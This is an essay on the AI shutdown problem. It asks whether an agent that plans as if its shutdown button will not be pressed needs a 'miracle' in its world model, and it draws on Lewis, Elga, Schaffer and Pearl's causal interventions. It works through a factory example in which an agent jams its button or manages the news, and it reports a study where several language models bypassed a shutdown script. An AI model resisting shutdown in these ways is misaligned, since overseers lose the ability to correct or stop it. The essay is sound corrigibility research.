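# Do Counterfactual Plans for Agent Shutdown Require a Miracle in the Agent's Model of Its World?

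## The shutdown button and why supposing it unpressed seems to need a miracle

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that does useful work, stops when someone presses its shutdown button, and tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press. It is part of the study of corrigibility, a system's readiness to tolerate correction by the people who run it. In one family of proposals, the agent chooses its actions as though nobody were going to press the button, or as though a press would have no effect, so it has nothing to gain by guarding the button.

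A supposition of this kind is the antecedent, or if-part, of a counterfactual, a conditional about what would be so if something, usually false, were so. People ordinarily use counterfactuals to plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) cites psychological evidence that people who think through how a mishap could have gone better do better at similar tasks afterwards. But counterfactuals raise an old puzzle. If the past and the laws of nature together determine that the overseer will press the button, then a world in which she does not press it must have a different past or contain a violation of those laws. Philosophers call such a violation a miracle. The puzzle raises the questions of whether an agent that plans with counterfactuals needs a miracle in its world model (its internal representation of how events depend on one another and on its own actions),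 and whether having one would make it behave any worse.

### Why an agent might jam its button

*ShutdownMod* (2026), which describes a method for testing how AI agents respond to shutdown requests in the middle of a task, defines the problem in one line, as that of building useful agents that do not resist shutdown. The fuller statement on which most later work draws comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They consider an agent that maximises expected utility: a utility function gives every outcome a number, and the agent picks the action with the highest average number, weighted by probability. The programmers have one function, U<sub>N</sub>, for normal operation, which may be flawed, and another, U<sub>S</sub>, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a function U that meets five desiderata:

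1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause the press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only in so far as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise the agent maximises U<sub>N</sub>.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the list's requirement that the agent not cause the button to be pressed, because we might welcome an agent that encouraged its own shutdown when its actions were leading to catastrophe.

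A simple machine is easy to shut down because one can program it to halt. Soares and colleagues point out that the difficulty starts with an agent that can consider disabling the switch or persuading the overseer not to use it. A small example shows why an agent might do either.

An agent runs a machine in a factory for one day. A fault lamp lights (F) with probability 0.2. If it lights, the overseer wants to stop the agent (H), so she presses the button (B) and the agent stops (S). With 1 for yes and 0 for no, H = F, B = H and S = B. A full day's work is worth 10 and a stopped day 0. Before the day starts, the agent can jam the button, which makes it impossible to press but reduces the day's value by 1.

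*Human Control* (2023) formally defines a shutdown problem as a causal model containing a path from the agent's first decision to the human, then to the agent's second decision (whether to obey), then to shutdown and finally to utility. The factory chain is similar but simpler because the stop is wired in, so the agent makes only the first decision, which is whether to jam.

The agent's calculation takes two lines:

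- Leave the button alone: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- Jam it: 10 − 1 = 9

The agent therefore jams the button, even though its utility function contains no term for survival or for the button. Being stopped would reduce its utility by 10, and it puts the chance of that at 0.2, so it will give up as much as 2 units of utility to eliminate the risk.

Giving the stopped day a better score is not a reliable fix. If a stopped day is worth c, leaving the button alone is worth 8 + 0.2c, and the agent still jams whenever c is below 5. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that if an action slightly lowers the agent's score and also lowers the chance of a press, the agent takes it whenever the value of being stopped is below some threshold. They also prove that a high enough value gives the agent a reason to get itself stopped. In the factory this happens when c is above 10, because a stop is then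 worth more than a day's work, and the agent might make the lamp light. With c at exactly 10 both incentives vanish (leaving is worth 10, jamming 9), but a number chosen in advance will not stay right. If the agent's prospects improve during the day, as in Soares and colleagues' example of a lottery win, it again has something to lose by stopping.

The factory agent has one goal by stipulation, so it illustrates an incentive to avoid shutdown without showing how common that incentive is in real systems. The usual argument that it is common is that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to avoid it. Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals, including respect for human wishes, and that what serves one of them need not serve the whole set. He also reviews the test evidence. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026),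 thirteen models worked through a list of mathematics problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, bypassed the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When a prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the behaviour disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to shut down. Thorstad concludes that such results give little support to a general claim about dangerous agents, which seems right for a single task in which little was at stake.

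### Planning as if no stop will come

If the agent instead chooses under the supposition that no stop will come (S = 0), leaving the button alone is worth 10 and jamming it is worth 9, so the agent has no reason to jam it and leaves it alone. The wiring in the real factory is unchanged, so the agent still stops if the overseer presses the button.

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, made this into a general design approach. His agent works out the best action in a planning world that its designers have deliberately made different from the real one, then performs that action in the real world. One use he describes is an emergency stop button.

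Soares and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method. They replaced the fixed score for a stopped day with a correction that gives the agent, if the button is pressed, the score it would have expected without a press. They proved that until such an agent learns whether the button has been pressed, it chooses exactly as a U<sub>N</sub>-maximiser would if it believed that no press was coming. They were not satisfied, because the agent can gain by arranging for a press whenever the news is bad, which makes an unpressed button a sign of good outcomes. They call this managing the news, and trace it to conditioning, which means restricting a probability distribution to the cases in which something is true. Conditioning on something also changes the probabilities of its causes. In the factory, an agent that conditions on S = 0 becomes certain that the lamp is dark. Soares and colleagues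 suggest that counterfactual reasoning might do better, but leave that to future work.

That suggestion relies on the hope that a counterfactual supposition can remove the stop while leaving the lamp, and whatever made it light, unchanged. The laws of nature are an obstacle to this.

### Law, determinism and miracle

Philosophers disagree about what laws of nature are. Some think laws make things happen, and others think they are the best summary of what does happen. A few deny that there are any laws, in which case determinism is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* reviews these positions. The puzzle needs only the assumption, stated in Lewis's (1979) *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, that a law is at least a regularity without exceptions.

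Determinism is the thesis that all later facts follow logically from the state of the world at one time together with the laws. Lewis gives an equivalent definition that is easier to apply to supposed worlds. Laws are deterministic if any two worlds that obey them perfectly are either exactly alike throughout all of time or not exactly alike through any stretch of it, so two such worlds cannot be exactly alike until noon and then differ.

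Two points from the encyclopedia's entry on determinism matter for the factory. First, determinism does not make the future predictable. The agent gives the lamp a probability of 0.2 because it does not know how worn the machine is, but the wear may still determine the outcome. Second, the earlier state that determines the future has to be the state of the whole world. The condition of the machine at dawn does not by itself entail that the overseer will press the button at ten, since something from outside the factory might prevent her.

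A miracle is an event in a supposed world that violates the laws of the actual world. It cannot violate the laws of the world in which it happens because, as Lewis observes, a regularity with an exception in some world is not a law of that world. The word therefore describes a relation between two worlds and implies nothing supernatural. A world with a miracle in it is logically consistent, but it is impossible under the actual world's laws.

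### The argument

Take a day on which the lamp does light and the overseer does press the button, and assume determinism. The agent's plan supposes that she does not press it. Four premises, each plausible when taken alone, lead to trouble:

1. *The past.* If she had not pressed the button, the world at dawn would still have been exactly as it was.
2. *The laws.* If she had not pressed the button, the actual laws of nature would still have held.
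3. *Determinism.* The state of the world at dawn and the laws together entail that she presses the button.
4. *Closure.* Whatever follows from things that would have been so would itself have been so.

So if she had not pressed the button, she would have pressed it, which leaves the agent no consistent day to plan in.

This argument applies one that Dorr (2016) gives in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* about a person who might have blinked. It concludes that if she had blinked, every actual truth would still have been true, including the truth that she did not blink. Dorr rejects the response that counterfactuals are therefore useless in a deterministic world, because people reason well about deterministic set-ups. If they are told how some dominoes stand, they can say which of them would ring the bell if it fell, and it is hard to believe that they are wrong every time. A planning agent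 needs counterfactuals to rank its options. If every lawful day with this past includes a press, and the agent may consider only those days, then it is vacuously true that leaving the button alone is worth 10 on every day without a press, and equally true that it is worth nothing, so the agent has no basis for a ranking. List (2022), in *Special-science counterfactuals*, makes the same point about history. If such counterfactuals were vacuously true, it would be as true as any other claim about Kennedy's survival that, had he survived, extraterrestrials would have invaded in 1964.

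Supposing the button unpressed is unproblematic in itself. In *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals*, Holguín and Teitel (2024) set aside antecedents that openly contradict the laws, such as a different cosmological constant, and those that require a different past at every moment. An unpressed button does neither. Some worlds without a press obey our laws, and some share our exact past, but determinism rules out a world without a press that does both.

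Something has to give, and there are several candidates.

- Break a law. Lewis does this, with a ranking of worlds by closeness to ours on which a small miracle shortly before the press costs less than a different history.
- Change the past. Dorr prefers to keep the laws and suppose that the world would have been slightly different all the way back.
- Describe less of the world. List argues that a description in terms of people and machines can leave open what a description in terms of particles settles.
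- Reject the logic that joins the premises. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, keeps both the past and the laws and gives up closure.
- Do without supposed worlds, and build the agent from dispositions or from preferences that apply only within a given case.

*Counterfactuals and temporal direction* presents the choice as one between the first two options, worlds that differ from ours at every earlier time and worlds that diverge from ours through a miracle. Those are the only options if one wants complete supposed worlds and ordinary logic. Closure is the least attractive premise to reject. Dorr concedes that it is doubtful when the antecedent is impossible or there are infinitely many premises, but he shows that the argument needs only a weaker principle restricted to possible antecedents and finitely many premises.

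Another objection is that the whole dispute rests on a mistake, because counterfactuals depend on context. With the lamp lit, someone can correctly say "if she hadn't pressed it, the machine would have run on with a fault" in one conversation and "if she hadn't pressed it, that would have been because there was no fault" in another. Lewis and Dorr restrict themselves to what they take to be the standard reading, on which the first remark is right. Holguín and Teitel reply that no such restriction leaves an interesting debate, because ordinary speakers stop holding the laws fixed in some contexts and the past in others. This may be a fair criticism of theories about English, but it helps a designer less than one might hope. Whatever English speakers do, she can choose what the agent holds fixed when it supposes the button unpressed, but as long as the agent's reasoning obeys closure, she cannot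 make it hold fixed both the entire past and all the laws.

### If the laws are indeterministic

The third premise may be false. If the laws leave some events to chance, history contains what List calls "forks in the road", points where it could have gone either way given the same past and laws. Suppose a random event inside the machine, such as a radioactive decay, determines whether the lamp lights. Then, after exactly the same dawn, the lamp could stay dark and nobody press the button, without any law being broken.

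It is unsettled whether the laws of physics allow such forks. List calls it a gamble to make an account of counterfactuals depend on the answer. Holguín and Teitel lean towards determinism and count nearly every candidate physical theory as deterministic, including the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and Bohm's, which adds hidden variables.

Chancy laws avoid the need for a miracle only if a chance event lies between what the agent holds fixed and the event it supposes away. If chance enters only before the lamp lights, and the agent holds fixed that the lamp is lit, then everything after that is determined. The lit lamp leads to the wish and the wish leads to the press, so supposing the button unpressed again requires a miracle.

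### Three things "requires a miracle" can mean

Three questions are easy to confuse. One is whether the supposed day breaks a physical law. The argument above is about this question, and the answer depends on whether the laws are deterministic and on how much of the past we hold fixed in the supposition.

Another question is whether the supposed day breaks a dependence in the agent's model. The factory model has four variables and three equations, none of which is a law of nature. B = H describes what a conscientious overseer does on a normal day. If the telephone rings as she reaches for the button, B = H can fail without any physical law being broken. Conversely, on a day when the lamp lights, an agent can suppose F = 0 and keep all three equations, since nothing in the model determines F. Yet if the exact state of the world at dawn determined that the lamp would light, a dark lamp after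 the same dawn would violate physical law. Whether the model's equations hold therefore doesn't settle whether the laws of nature do.

The agent does not seem to have to believe anything impossible, because supposing something is different from believing it. Someone who works out where she would be now if she had missed her train does not think that she missed it. An agent of the kind Holtman describes can keep an accurate estimate of 0.2 for the probability of a press in one model and plan with another in which the press never stops it. The theorem of Soares and colleagues is likewise about how the agent chooses, and involves no false belief on the agent's part. Planning this way may still cause some of the problems that a false belief would, because the agent acts in the real factory on a plan made for the supposed one. An agent that plans only for days without a stop will make no effort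 to ensure that a stop goes smoothly.

An agent can also think about both outcomes without a miracle. At dawn the factory agent does not know whether the lamp will light. It considers days on which the machine is badly worn, the lamp lights and the overseer presses the button, and days on which the machine is sound and she does not press it. Each kind of day has its own past, and each obeys the laws. The calculation that gave 8 and 9 used both kinds. If "suppose no press" means only "consider the days without a press", the agent can use the days with a sound machine. It can do so even if the machine is in fact worn, because at dawn it could not rule out either past.

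The conflict appears when the agent supposes that the press doesn't happen but leaves the causes of the press unchanged. It may have seen the lamp light and still plan on S = 0. Or it may plan at dawn with a 0.2 chance of a fault and no chance of a stop, which puts a fifth of its plan's weight on days with F = 1 and S = 0, a combination that its own equations exclude. A designer might still want this, because the lamp carries information about the machine. If supposing no press also means supposing no fault, the agent plans every day for a machine in good order and neglects precautions that a one-in-five chance of a fault would justify. If the agent keeps the chance of a fault, it is wrong only about the switch and not about the machine, but its plan then includes combinations of lamp and switch that its equations rule out.

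## Lewis's similarity ordering and where it places the miracle

If the lamp is lit and the agent supposes the button unpressed, it must also suppose that something between the lamp and the press went differently, and it needs a rule for deciding what. Nelson Goodman ran into the general problem in 1947 with a dry match that nobody struck. "If someone had struck it, it would have lit" seems true. But if we hold fixed that the match did not light, along with other conditions such as the presence of oxygen, we will conclude that a struck match would have been wet. *Counterfactual Conditionals* (Dohrn 2020) traces how this led Goodman into a circle. To know which facts we may keep when we suppose something, we must already know which of them would still have been true.

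Robert Stalnaker and then Lewis avoided the circle by ranking whole worlds. On Lewis's definition, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but not C. Where there is a set of closest A-worlds, C must hold in all of them. Stalnaker assumed there is always exactly one closest A-world, but Lewis allowed ties because nothing settles, for example, whether Bizet and Verdi would both have been French or both Italian if they had been compatriots. If C holds in some of the closest A-worlds but not in others, the conditional is false.

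This definition settles very little beyond the logic of counterfactuals. Hájek points out in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* that the same patterns of argument would be valid if we ranked worlds by size, by smelliness or even by how little they resemble ours. The account's implications for an unpressed button therefore depend entirely on how it orders the worlds.

### Nixon's button and the four-part ranking

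Lewis at first ordered worlds by overall resemblance, in the familiar sense. In 1975 Kit Fine showed why that fails. Suppose that Nixon never presses the nuclear button and that there is never a nuclear war. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" may still be true. But a world destroyed by nuclear war resembles ours far less than one in which he presses the button, a wire fails and no war follows. If closeness is overall resemblance, the world with the failed wire is closer to ours and the counterfactual is false.

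Lewis's reply in 1979 was to look for an ordering that gives such counterfactuals the truth values people expect. As *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* stresses, it is a mistake to read him as relying on anyone's offhand impression of which world is more like ours. His ordering has four criteria:

1. Above all, avoid large violations of law that involve many places and many kinds of process.
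2. Next, make the region of space and time in which the supposed world matches ours exactly as large as possible.
3. Next, avoid even small, local violations.
4. Give approximate match little or no weight.

Suppose, in Fine's case, that Nixon's world is deterministic. A world where he presses the button and every law of ours holds differs from ours at every moment, so it does as badly as possible on the second criterion. Another world matches ours exactly until just before the press, when a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain. Our laws hold from then on, and the missiles launch. This war world contains one small miracle but matches ours exactly throughout the earlier past. Since the second criterion outranks the third, it is closer to ours than the lawful world is.

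In Fine's rival world, a second small miracle stops the signal in the wire and prevents the war, but pressing the button has already left traces. Nixon remembers it, his fingerprint is on the button, part of the wire is slightly warm, and light from his moving hand has gone out of the window. These traces have further effects, so the later history of this world resembles ours without ever matching it exactly. Approximate match has little or no weight, and the second miracle counts against this world under the third criterion, so the war world is still closer. Schaffer (2004), in *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity*, adds the remaining candidate, a world where every trace disappears. It matches our future exactly, but the first criterion rules it out because it needs separate miracles in Nixon's memory, the wire, the air and the departing light.

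Lewis thus needs two kinds of miracle to differ greatly in size. A divergence miracle, which takes a supposed world off our history, can be small. He thinks a convergence miracle, which brings such a world back onto our history, has to be enormous, because an event leaves very many traces and many separate groups of them are each enough, given the laws, to entail that it happened. This difference is why the future depends on the present but the past does not. Lewis left temporal order out of his four criteria because he did not want to rule out backward causation by definition.

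### Where the miracle falls in the factory

Suppose the lamp lights at 9:50 on a day when the machine is faulty. At 9:55 the overseer begins to want to stop the agent, and at 10:00 she presses the button. What would have happened if she had not pressed it at 10:00?

A world that keeps all the laws has a different past all the way back, which the ranking treats as a heavy cost. (Dorr disagrees, on the ground that the differences might stay microscopic until shortly before the press.) That leaves worlds with one small miracle, which can fall at several points:

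| Where the law fails | Lamp F | Wish H | Press B | Exact match with the actual day until about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the machine, before the lamp lights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9:50 |
| In the overseer's brain, as she decides | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9:55 |
| In the nerves of her finger, as she reaches | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10:00 |

All three tie on the first and third criteria, so the second decides, and the last row is closest. So if she had not pressed the button, she would still have wanted to. In the agent's model, the equation that fails is B = H, the last one before the press. If the agent instead supposes that it does not stop, the miracle moves later still, to the electrical contact. In that case she presses the button, nothing happens, and the equation that fails is S = B.

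However, the second criterion cannot delay the miracle until just before the event. Beebee (2003), in *Local Miracle Compatibilism*, supposes that she stays at her desk and asks what would have been true if she had arrived at the pub in ten minutes' time. In one world, she sits there for 9 minutes and 59.9 seconds, vanishes and reappears in the pub's doorway. In another, a few extra neurons fire after five minutes, she wants a beer, and she walks to the pub. The first world has nearly five more minutes of exact match, but relocating that many molecules is arguably a large miracle, so the second world is closer. Dorr shows that without this limit, it would be true that if he had started driving at noon, he would have crashed from surprise at suddenly finding himself in the car.

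Stopping a finger dead a millimetre above the button would probably also take too large a miracle, but making a nerve signal fail half a second earlier would not. Lewis therefore allows a short transition before the supposed event, during which events already differ from what actually happened, though dawn is unaffected. He keeps the premise about the past in the argument that left the agent with no consistent day to plan in, and rejects the premise that the actual laws would still have held.

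The position of the miracle doesn't affect whether the agent should jam the button, because on any day without a press, leaving the button alone is worth 10 and jamming it 9. The position does affect choices that depend on the lamp. Suppose that an untreated fault spoils 4 units of the day's work, and that the agent can prevent this by giving up 1 unit. If the miracle keeps the lamp dark, taking the precaution is worth 9 and skipping it 10, but if the lamp is lit, skipping it is worth only 6. Lewis's ranking keeps the lamp lit and so favors the precaution, which is what a designer would want from an agent that has seen the lamp.

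The second and third rows differ just after ten. An overseer who has changed her mind walks away, while one whose finger has failed tries again. By then the laws are back in force, so her second attempt works and the agent stops at two seconds past ten. An agent that supposes only that she does not press at ten therefore gains just two seconds. It has to suppose that she does not press all day, and the ranking is less clear for that antecedent. In one candidate world, her finger fails at ten and at every later attempt. In another, a single miracle in a few neurons at the last possible moment makes her drop the idea for good. Exact match lasts perhaps half a second longer in the finger world, so that world ranks higher unless its repeated failures add up to a large violation. Lewis does not say how many small violations make a large one, so the ranking does not settle whether the agent should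 plan for an overseer who has lost interest or for one who keeps trying to press the button.

### When the latest moment is the wrong one

John Pollock found a case in which the preference for late divergence gives the wrong answer. He leaves his coat in a bar, and two potential thieves pass it, one at ten in the evening and one at midnight, but neither takes it. Lewis's ranking implies that if someone had stolen the coat, the theft would have happened at midnight, because a midnight theft preserves two more hours of exact match. Yet nothing in the story favours the second thief over the first.

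Hájek strengthens the example. He did not click his fingers at any time last year. The ranking implies that if he had, he would have done so at the last stroke of midnight on New Year's Eve, and that if everyone who failed to click had clicked, they would all have done so at that instant. It also implies that if a radioactive atom had decayed during the year, it would have done so in the final second. This conflicts with probability, because the chance of the atom decaying in a given second, as assessed at the start of the year, falls slightly with each successive second and is lowest for the last.

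A version of this arises in the factory. Suppose that on a quiet day, with the lamp dark, the agent estimates how much a press would have reduced output. For simplicity, assume that output accumulates evenly over an eight-hour shift, so that a stop halfway through reduces it by 5. On Lewis's ranking, if the overseer had pressed the button at some time that day, she would have pressed it at the end of the shift, when a stop has no effect on output. An agent that reasoned this way would see no point in jamming the button, but only because it misjudged how much a press would reduce output.

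The best reply is one that Hájek himself finds in Lewis's paper. Lewis's argument supports only the claim that "a lot of" exact match justifies a small miracle, which doesn't require maximizing the match. If a couple more hours of match make no difference compared with the whole of previous history, the two thefts tie in similarity, and it is no longer true that the coat would have been stolen at midnight.

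This seems right about the coat, but it causes a problem in the factory case. If two hours are negligible, so are five minutes. The world in which the overseer changes her mind then ties with the one in which her finger fails, so it is no longer true that she would still have wished to press. The world with the dark lamp ties as well, which removes the case for the precaution. A threshold of one minute would save these results, but nothing in Lewis's account supports one minute over two hours.

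A designer can also avoid the problem by stating the time of the supposed event. With "if she had pressed at eleven", the ranking determines only when the miracle occurs, and placing the miracle late is much less objectionable than placing the theft late. This does not help a theory of English, since people say "if someone had stolen my coat" without giving a time.

Hájek's complaint is more general and would apply to any ordering. He regards counterfactuals as predictions made from a hypothetical starting point, and nobody predicts the future by asking which outcome would be most like something else. An account based only on the top-ranked worlds ignores others that had a real chance of coming about. "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" sounds false even if Rome is much easier to get to. Similarly, she might not have pressed because of a failed nerve, a ringing telephone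 or second thoughts, and an agent that plans only for the failed nerve is planning for a rare event. Hájek would replace similarity with the conditional chances of the various outcomes given the antecedent.

Lewis's defender can answthat using chances still leaves the choice that the ranking was meant to settle. Hájek requires the antecedent to have had some chance at an appropriate time, and the result depends on the time chosen. In the factory, if we start from dawn, the probability of a fault given no press is zero, because the agent's equations then make a dark lamp certain. If we start from 9:58, the lamp is already lit. Hájek's criticism still seems to succeed against the ranking as an account of vague antecedents, because a planner that has to weigh several ways a press might fail to happen needs probabilities, which the ranking does not provide.

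### Small miracles after the event

Pollock and Hájek accept that the counterfactual world diverges from our history and never rejoins it. In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga argues against Lewis's claim that rejoining our history requires a large miracle.

In Elga's example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it is cooked. Lewis's account requires that a small miracle before 8:00 could have prevented the cracking, and that no small miracle after 8:00 could produce a history in which she never cracked the egg. Elga argues against the second claim.

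1. Take the exact state of the world at 8:05 and run the laws backwards. The egg uncooks, vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converge on it, and together they throw it up into its shell.
2. This backward process depends on extremely fine coordination among the particles. Of all the microscopic arrangements that look like a cooked egg in a pan, only a tiny and scattered fraction lead back to a shell.
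3. So almost any slight change to the state at 8:05 destroys the coordination. Shift a few molecules in the pan, and they knock their neighbours off course, these disturb others, and the converging waves never form.
4. Run the laws backwards from the altered state, and the egg just sits in the pan. It was never in the shell, and Gretta never cracked it.

The resulting world contains one small miracle, at 8:05, and matches ours exactly from then on. In this world, the egg began long ago as a puddle of rotten slime in the pan and gradually became fresher and warmer. Gretta remembers cracking an egg, and her neighbour has a video of it, but both are false. Lewis had reasoned that a world without the cracking would have no traces of a cracking until a miracle produced them. Elga replies that the traces can already be there and be misleading, so no large miracle has to create them.

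Elga offers the third step as a plausible empirical claim. It holds best where the parts of a system interact strongly, as when milk mixes into coffee or a glass shatters. Pressing a button also makes noise and heat, so there is no obvious reason why the factory should be exempt. If we change a few molecules at 10:05 in the right way and run the laws backwards, we get a day on which the overseer never pressed the button, although she remembers pressing it and the agent is standing idle. This world requires one small miracle, as does the world with the failed finger. It doesn't exactly match actual history before 10:05, but it does ever after. If the two stretches are equally large, the worlds tie, and "if she had not pressed the button, the agent would have gone on working" is false. If more of history lies after ten o'clock than before it, the result is worse, because the world with the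 idle agent is closer. The value of 10 that the agent assigns to an unstopped day depends on that counterfactual.

Schaffer reports that Lewis acknowledged the problem and considered revisions but, as far as Schaffer knows, never settled on one. Lewis might have counted the unrotting slime against similarity as a freakish coincidence, as he did with certain lawful but remarkable events that he called quasi-miracles. A cruder remedy is to count only match before the supposed event. Lewis could not easily accept this, because his theory was supposed to explain why the past is fixed, and the remedy assumes it. Someone building an agent doesn't need to explain that, so she can write the direction of time into the ordering, and Elga's world no longer counts as one of the most similar.

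### Counting only what the press does not affect

Schaffer's own remedy keeps Lewis's ranking but counts match, exact or approximate, only in regions causally independent of whether the antecedent is true. The cooked egg at 8:05 depends on whether Gretta cracked it, so matching it doesn't make Elga's world more similar to the actual one, but matching the morning before the cracking still does.

He arrives at this through several other counterexamples. In one, due to Ryan Wasserman, a beetle sits in a sealed box with a button wired to a nuclear bomb. It never bumps the button, and soon afterwards something completely erases the box and its contents. Had the beetle bumped the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But all traces of a bump would have been erased with the box, so one small miracle in the wire would restore exact match with the peaceful future, and Lewis's reply to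 Fine no longer works. On Schaffer's version, matching the peaceful future doesn't count towards similarity, because that future depends on whether the button is bumped. The miracle in the wire therefore only makes the world less similar to ours.

In another case, due to Sidney Morgenbesser, a man bets on heads while an indeterministic coin is in the air, and it lands tails. Most people agree that if he had bet on tails, he would have won. Lewis's ranking implies only that he might have won. A world where the coin still lands tails and he wins is no closer than one where it lands heads and he loses again, because each preserves only one of the two actual facts, that the coin landed tails and that he lost. Schaffer breaks the tie by noting that the bet affects whether he wins but not how the coin lands.

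In the factory case, his rule gives the same result as maximal match. The press causes neither the lamp nor the wish, so both count towards similarity and both stay as they were. But the rule measures match in the same way as Lewis's second criterion, so it has the same problem with Pollock's coat. In the sense that matters to Lewis, both bar scenes before midnight are independent of whether someone steals the coat, at least until the earlier thief acts, and the later theft still preserves more of the evening.

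The usual worry about Schaffer's rule is that it is circular, because Lewis wanted to explain causation through counterfactuals and the rule uses causation to evaluate them. Schaffer thinks the circle is harmless. Even if he is wrong, an agent's designer can accept the circularity because she would specify the factory's causal structure herself.

The rule is also difficult to apply in practice. Schaffer concedes in a note on the coin that, strictly speaking, a different bet would disturb the air and the light, and so alter the coin's path slightly. Hardly anything that happens after an event is wholly independent of it. The rule works only if we ignore such influences and use a simplified model of what affects what. That causal model, more than the similarity of worlds, then determines which counterfactuals are true.

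### Does holding back mean breaking a law?

On Lewis's account, if the overseer had not pressed the button, a law of our world would have had an exception. This may suggest that she could not have held back, since people cannot break laws of nature. Peter van Inwagen draws the same conclusion about every act in his Consequence Argument. If determinism is true, what we do follows from the past and the laws, and since we can make neither false, we can never do otherwise.

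Lewis answered in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981) by separating two senses of "able to break a law", which Beebee calls weak and strong ability. A person has a weak ability if she can do something such that, if she did it, a law would be broken, but not by her act or any of its effects. She has a strong ability if she can do something that would itself break a law, such as throwing a stone faster than light, or would cause something else that did. Lewis thinks ordinary people have only the weak ability. The overseer could have held back, and if she had, a small miracle would have happened just beforehand, but she would not have caused it.

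Beebee argues that Lewis is not entitled to deny the strong ability. Lewis defines a law-breaking event as one that cannot happen in any world where all our laws are true. This definition covers the faster-than-light stone but not her arrival at the pub, because she could have walked there. Yet if she gets there by vanishing from her desk, her arrival plainly breaks a law. Kuźniar (2021), in *On the Concept of a Law-Breaking Event*, also finds the definition too narrow. Once we take account of an event's circumstances, an ordinary act can be law-breaking, so Lewis needs a reason why the miracle must come before the act. His second criterion favors a later miracle, since every moment of delay extends the exact match with the actual world.

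He could reply that a hand movement with no decision behind it is not an act, so the miracle has to come before or during the decision. This reply works for pressing a button but less well for deciding. Deciding is also something people do, and the latest small miracle in that case may be the decision itself.

Beebee attributes the problem to Lewis's view of laws. If laws only summarise what happens, they do not constrain anyone, and it is hard to see why they should permit a miracle just before an act but not in the act itself. If laws do constrain what happens, they forbid both. *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited* takes a position between Lewis and van Inwagen. It defends Lewis's claim that acting freely in a deterministic world does not require the ability to perform miracles, but argues that, given his view of laws, he cannot show that we lack that ability.

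The factory agent can plan without settling what the overseer is able to do. It only needs to know what each of its own options, leaving the button alone or jamming it, would lead to if she did not press the button. It can take either option without performing a miracle.

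## Setting a variable in a causal model: does an intervention break a law?

Schaffer's version of the ranking works only with a simplified model of what affects what. Pearl, a computer scientist whose methods underlie much of modern causal modelling, computes counterfactuals directly from such a model, without the ranking (*Structural counterfactuals*, 2013). To suppose that the button is unpressed, he replaces one equation and solves the others again. Replacing an equation looks much like a small miracle, but whether it is one depends on what the equations describe.

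### Equations for the factory

A structural model has two sets of variables. Background variables get their values from outside the model. Every other variable has a structural equation, which computes its value from the values of other variables. In the factory, the lamp F is a background variable with a 0.2 chance of being 1. The agent's own choice, J, is another, and equals 1 if the agent jams the button. If V is the value of the day, the equations are:

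- H := F
- B := H × (1 − J)
- S := B
- V := 10 × (1 − S) − J

The sign := gives each equation a direction. The overseer's wish determines whether she presses, not the other way around, but the plain equation B = H would hold whichever determined the other. Once F and J have values, the equations determine every other variable.

### Computing do(B=0)

Pearl writes do(B=0) for an intervention that sets B to 0. To work out what would have happened under it, the agent takes three steps:

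1. *Infer the background conditions.* It updates the probabilities of the background variables on everything it has observed.
2. *Replace one equation.* It deletes the equation for B and writes B := 0 in its place.
3. *Recompute what lies downstream.* It solves the changed set of equations.

Suppose the agent has seen the lamp light. The first step gives F = 1, and the second makes the press independent of the wish. In the third, H is still 1, but S is 0 and V is 10 − J. Leaving the button alone is therefore worth 10 and jamming it 9, so the agent leaves it alone. At dawn, before the agent has observed anything, the lamp still has a 0.2 chance of lighting, but V no longer depends on the lamp, so the two values are again 10 and 9.

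To work out what the day would have been worth if no one had stopped it, an agent must first infer from the button press that the lamp was lit, and then delete the equation connecting the two, because after the deletion the press carries no information about the lamp.

Observing that nobody presses the button differs from setting the button to "unpressed". The table shows how each affects the agent's probabilities at dawn if the agent leaves the button alone.

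| Kind of day | F, H, B, S | At dawn | Given B = 0 | Under do(B=0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound machine | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Fault, press | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fault, no press | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

So P(F=1 | B=0) = 0/0.8 = 0, while P(F=1 | do(B=0)) = 0.2. Conditioning discards the days with a fault, whereas the intervention keeps them and changes only what happens at the button. This difference affects the agent's other choices. Suppose that at dawn it can give up half a unit for a precaution that prevents a loss of 4 units if there is a fault. Under do(B=0), taking the precaution is worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 and skipping it is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, so the agent takes it. Under conditioning, skipping it is worth 10, so the agent skips it.

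### Why replacing an equation looks like a miracle

With the lamp lit, the original equations give B = 1. If the agent added B = 0 without deleting anything, the equations would have no solution. This is a small version of the argument that the agent had no consistent day to plan in. In a note, Pearl credits Herbert Simon and Nicholas Rescher with coming close to his definition in 1966, but they could not remove this contradiction because they had no operation for deleting an equation.

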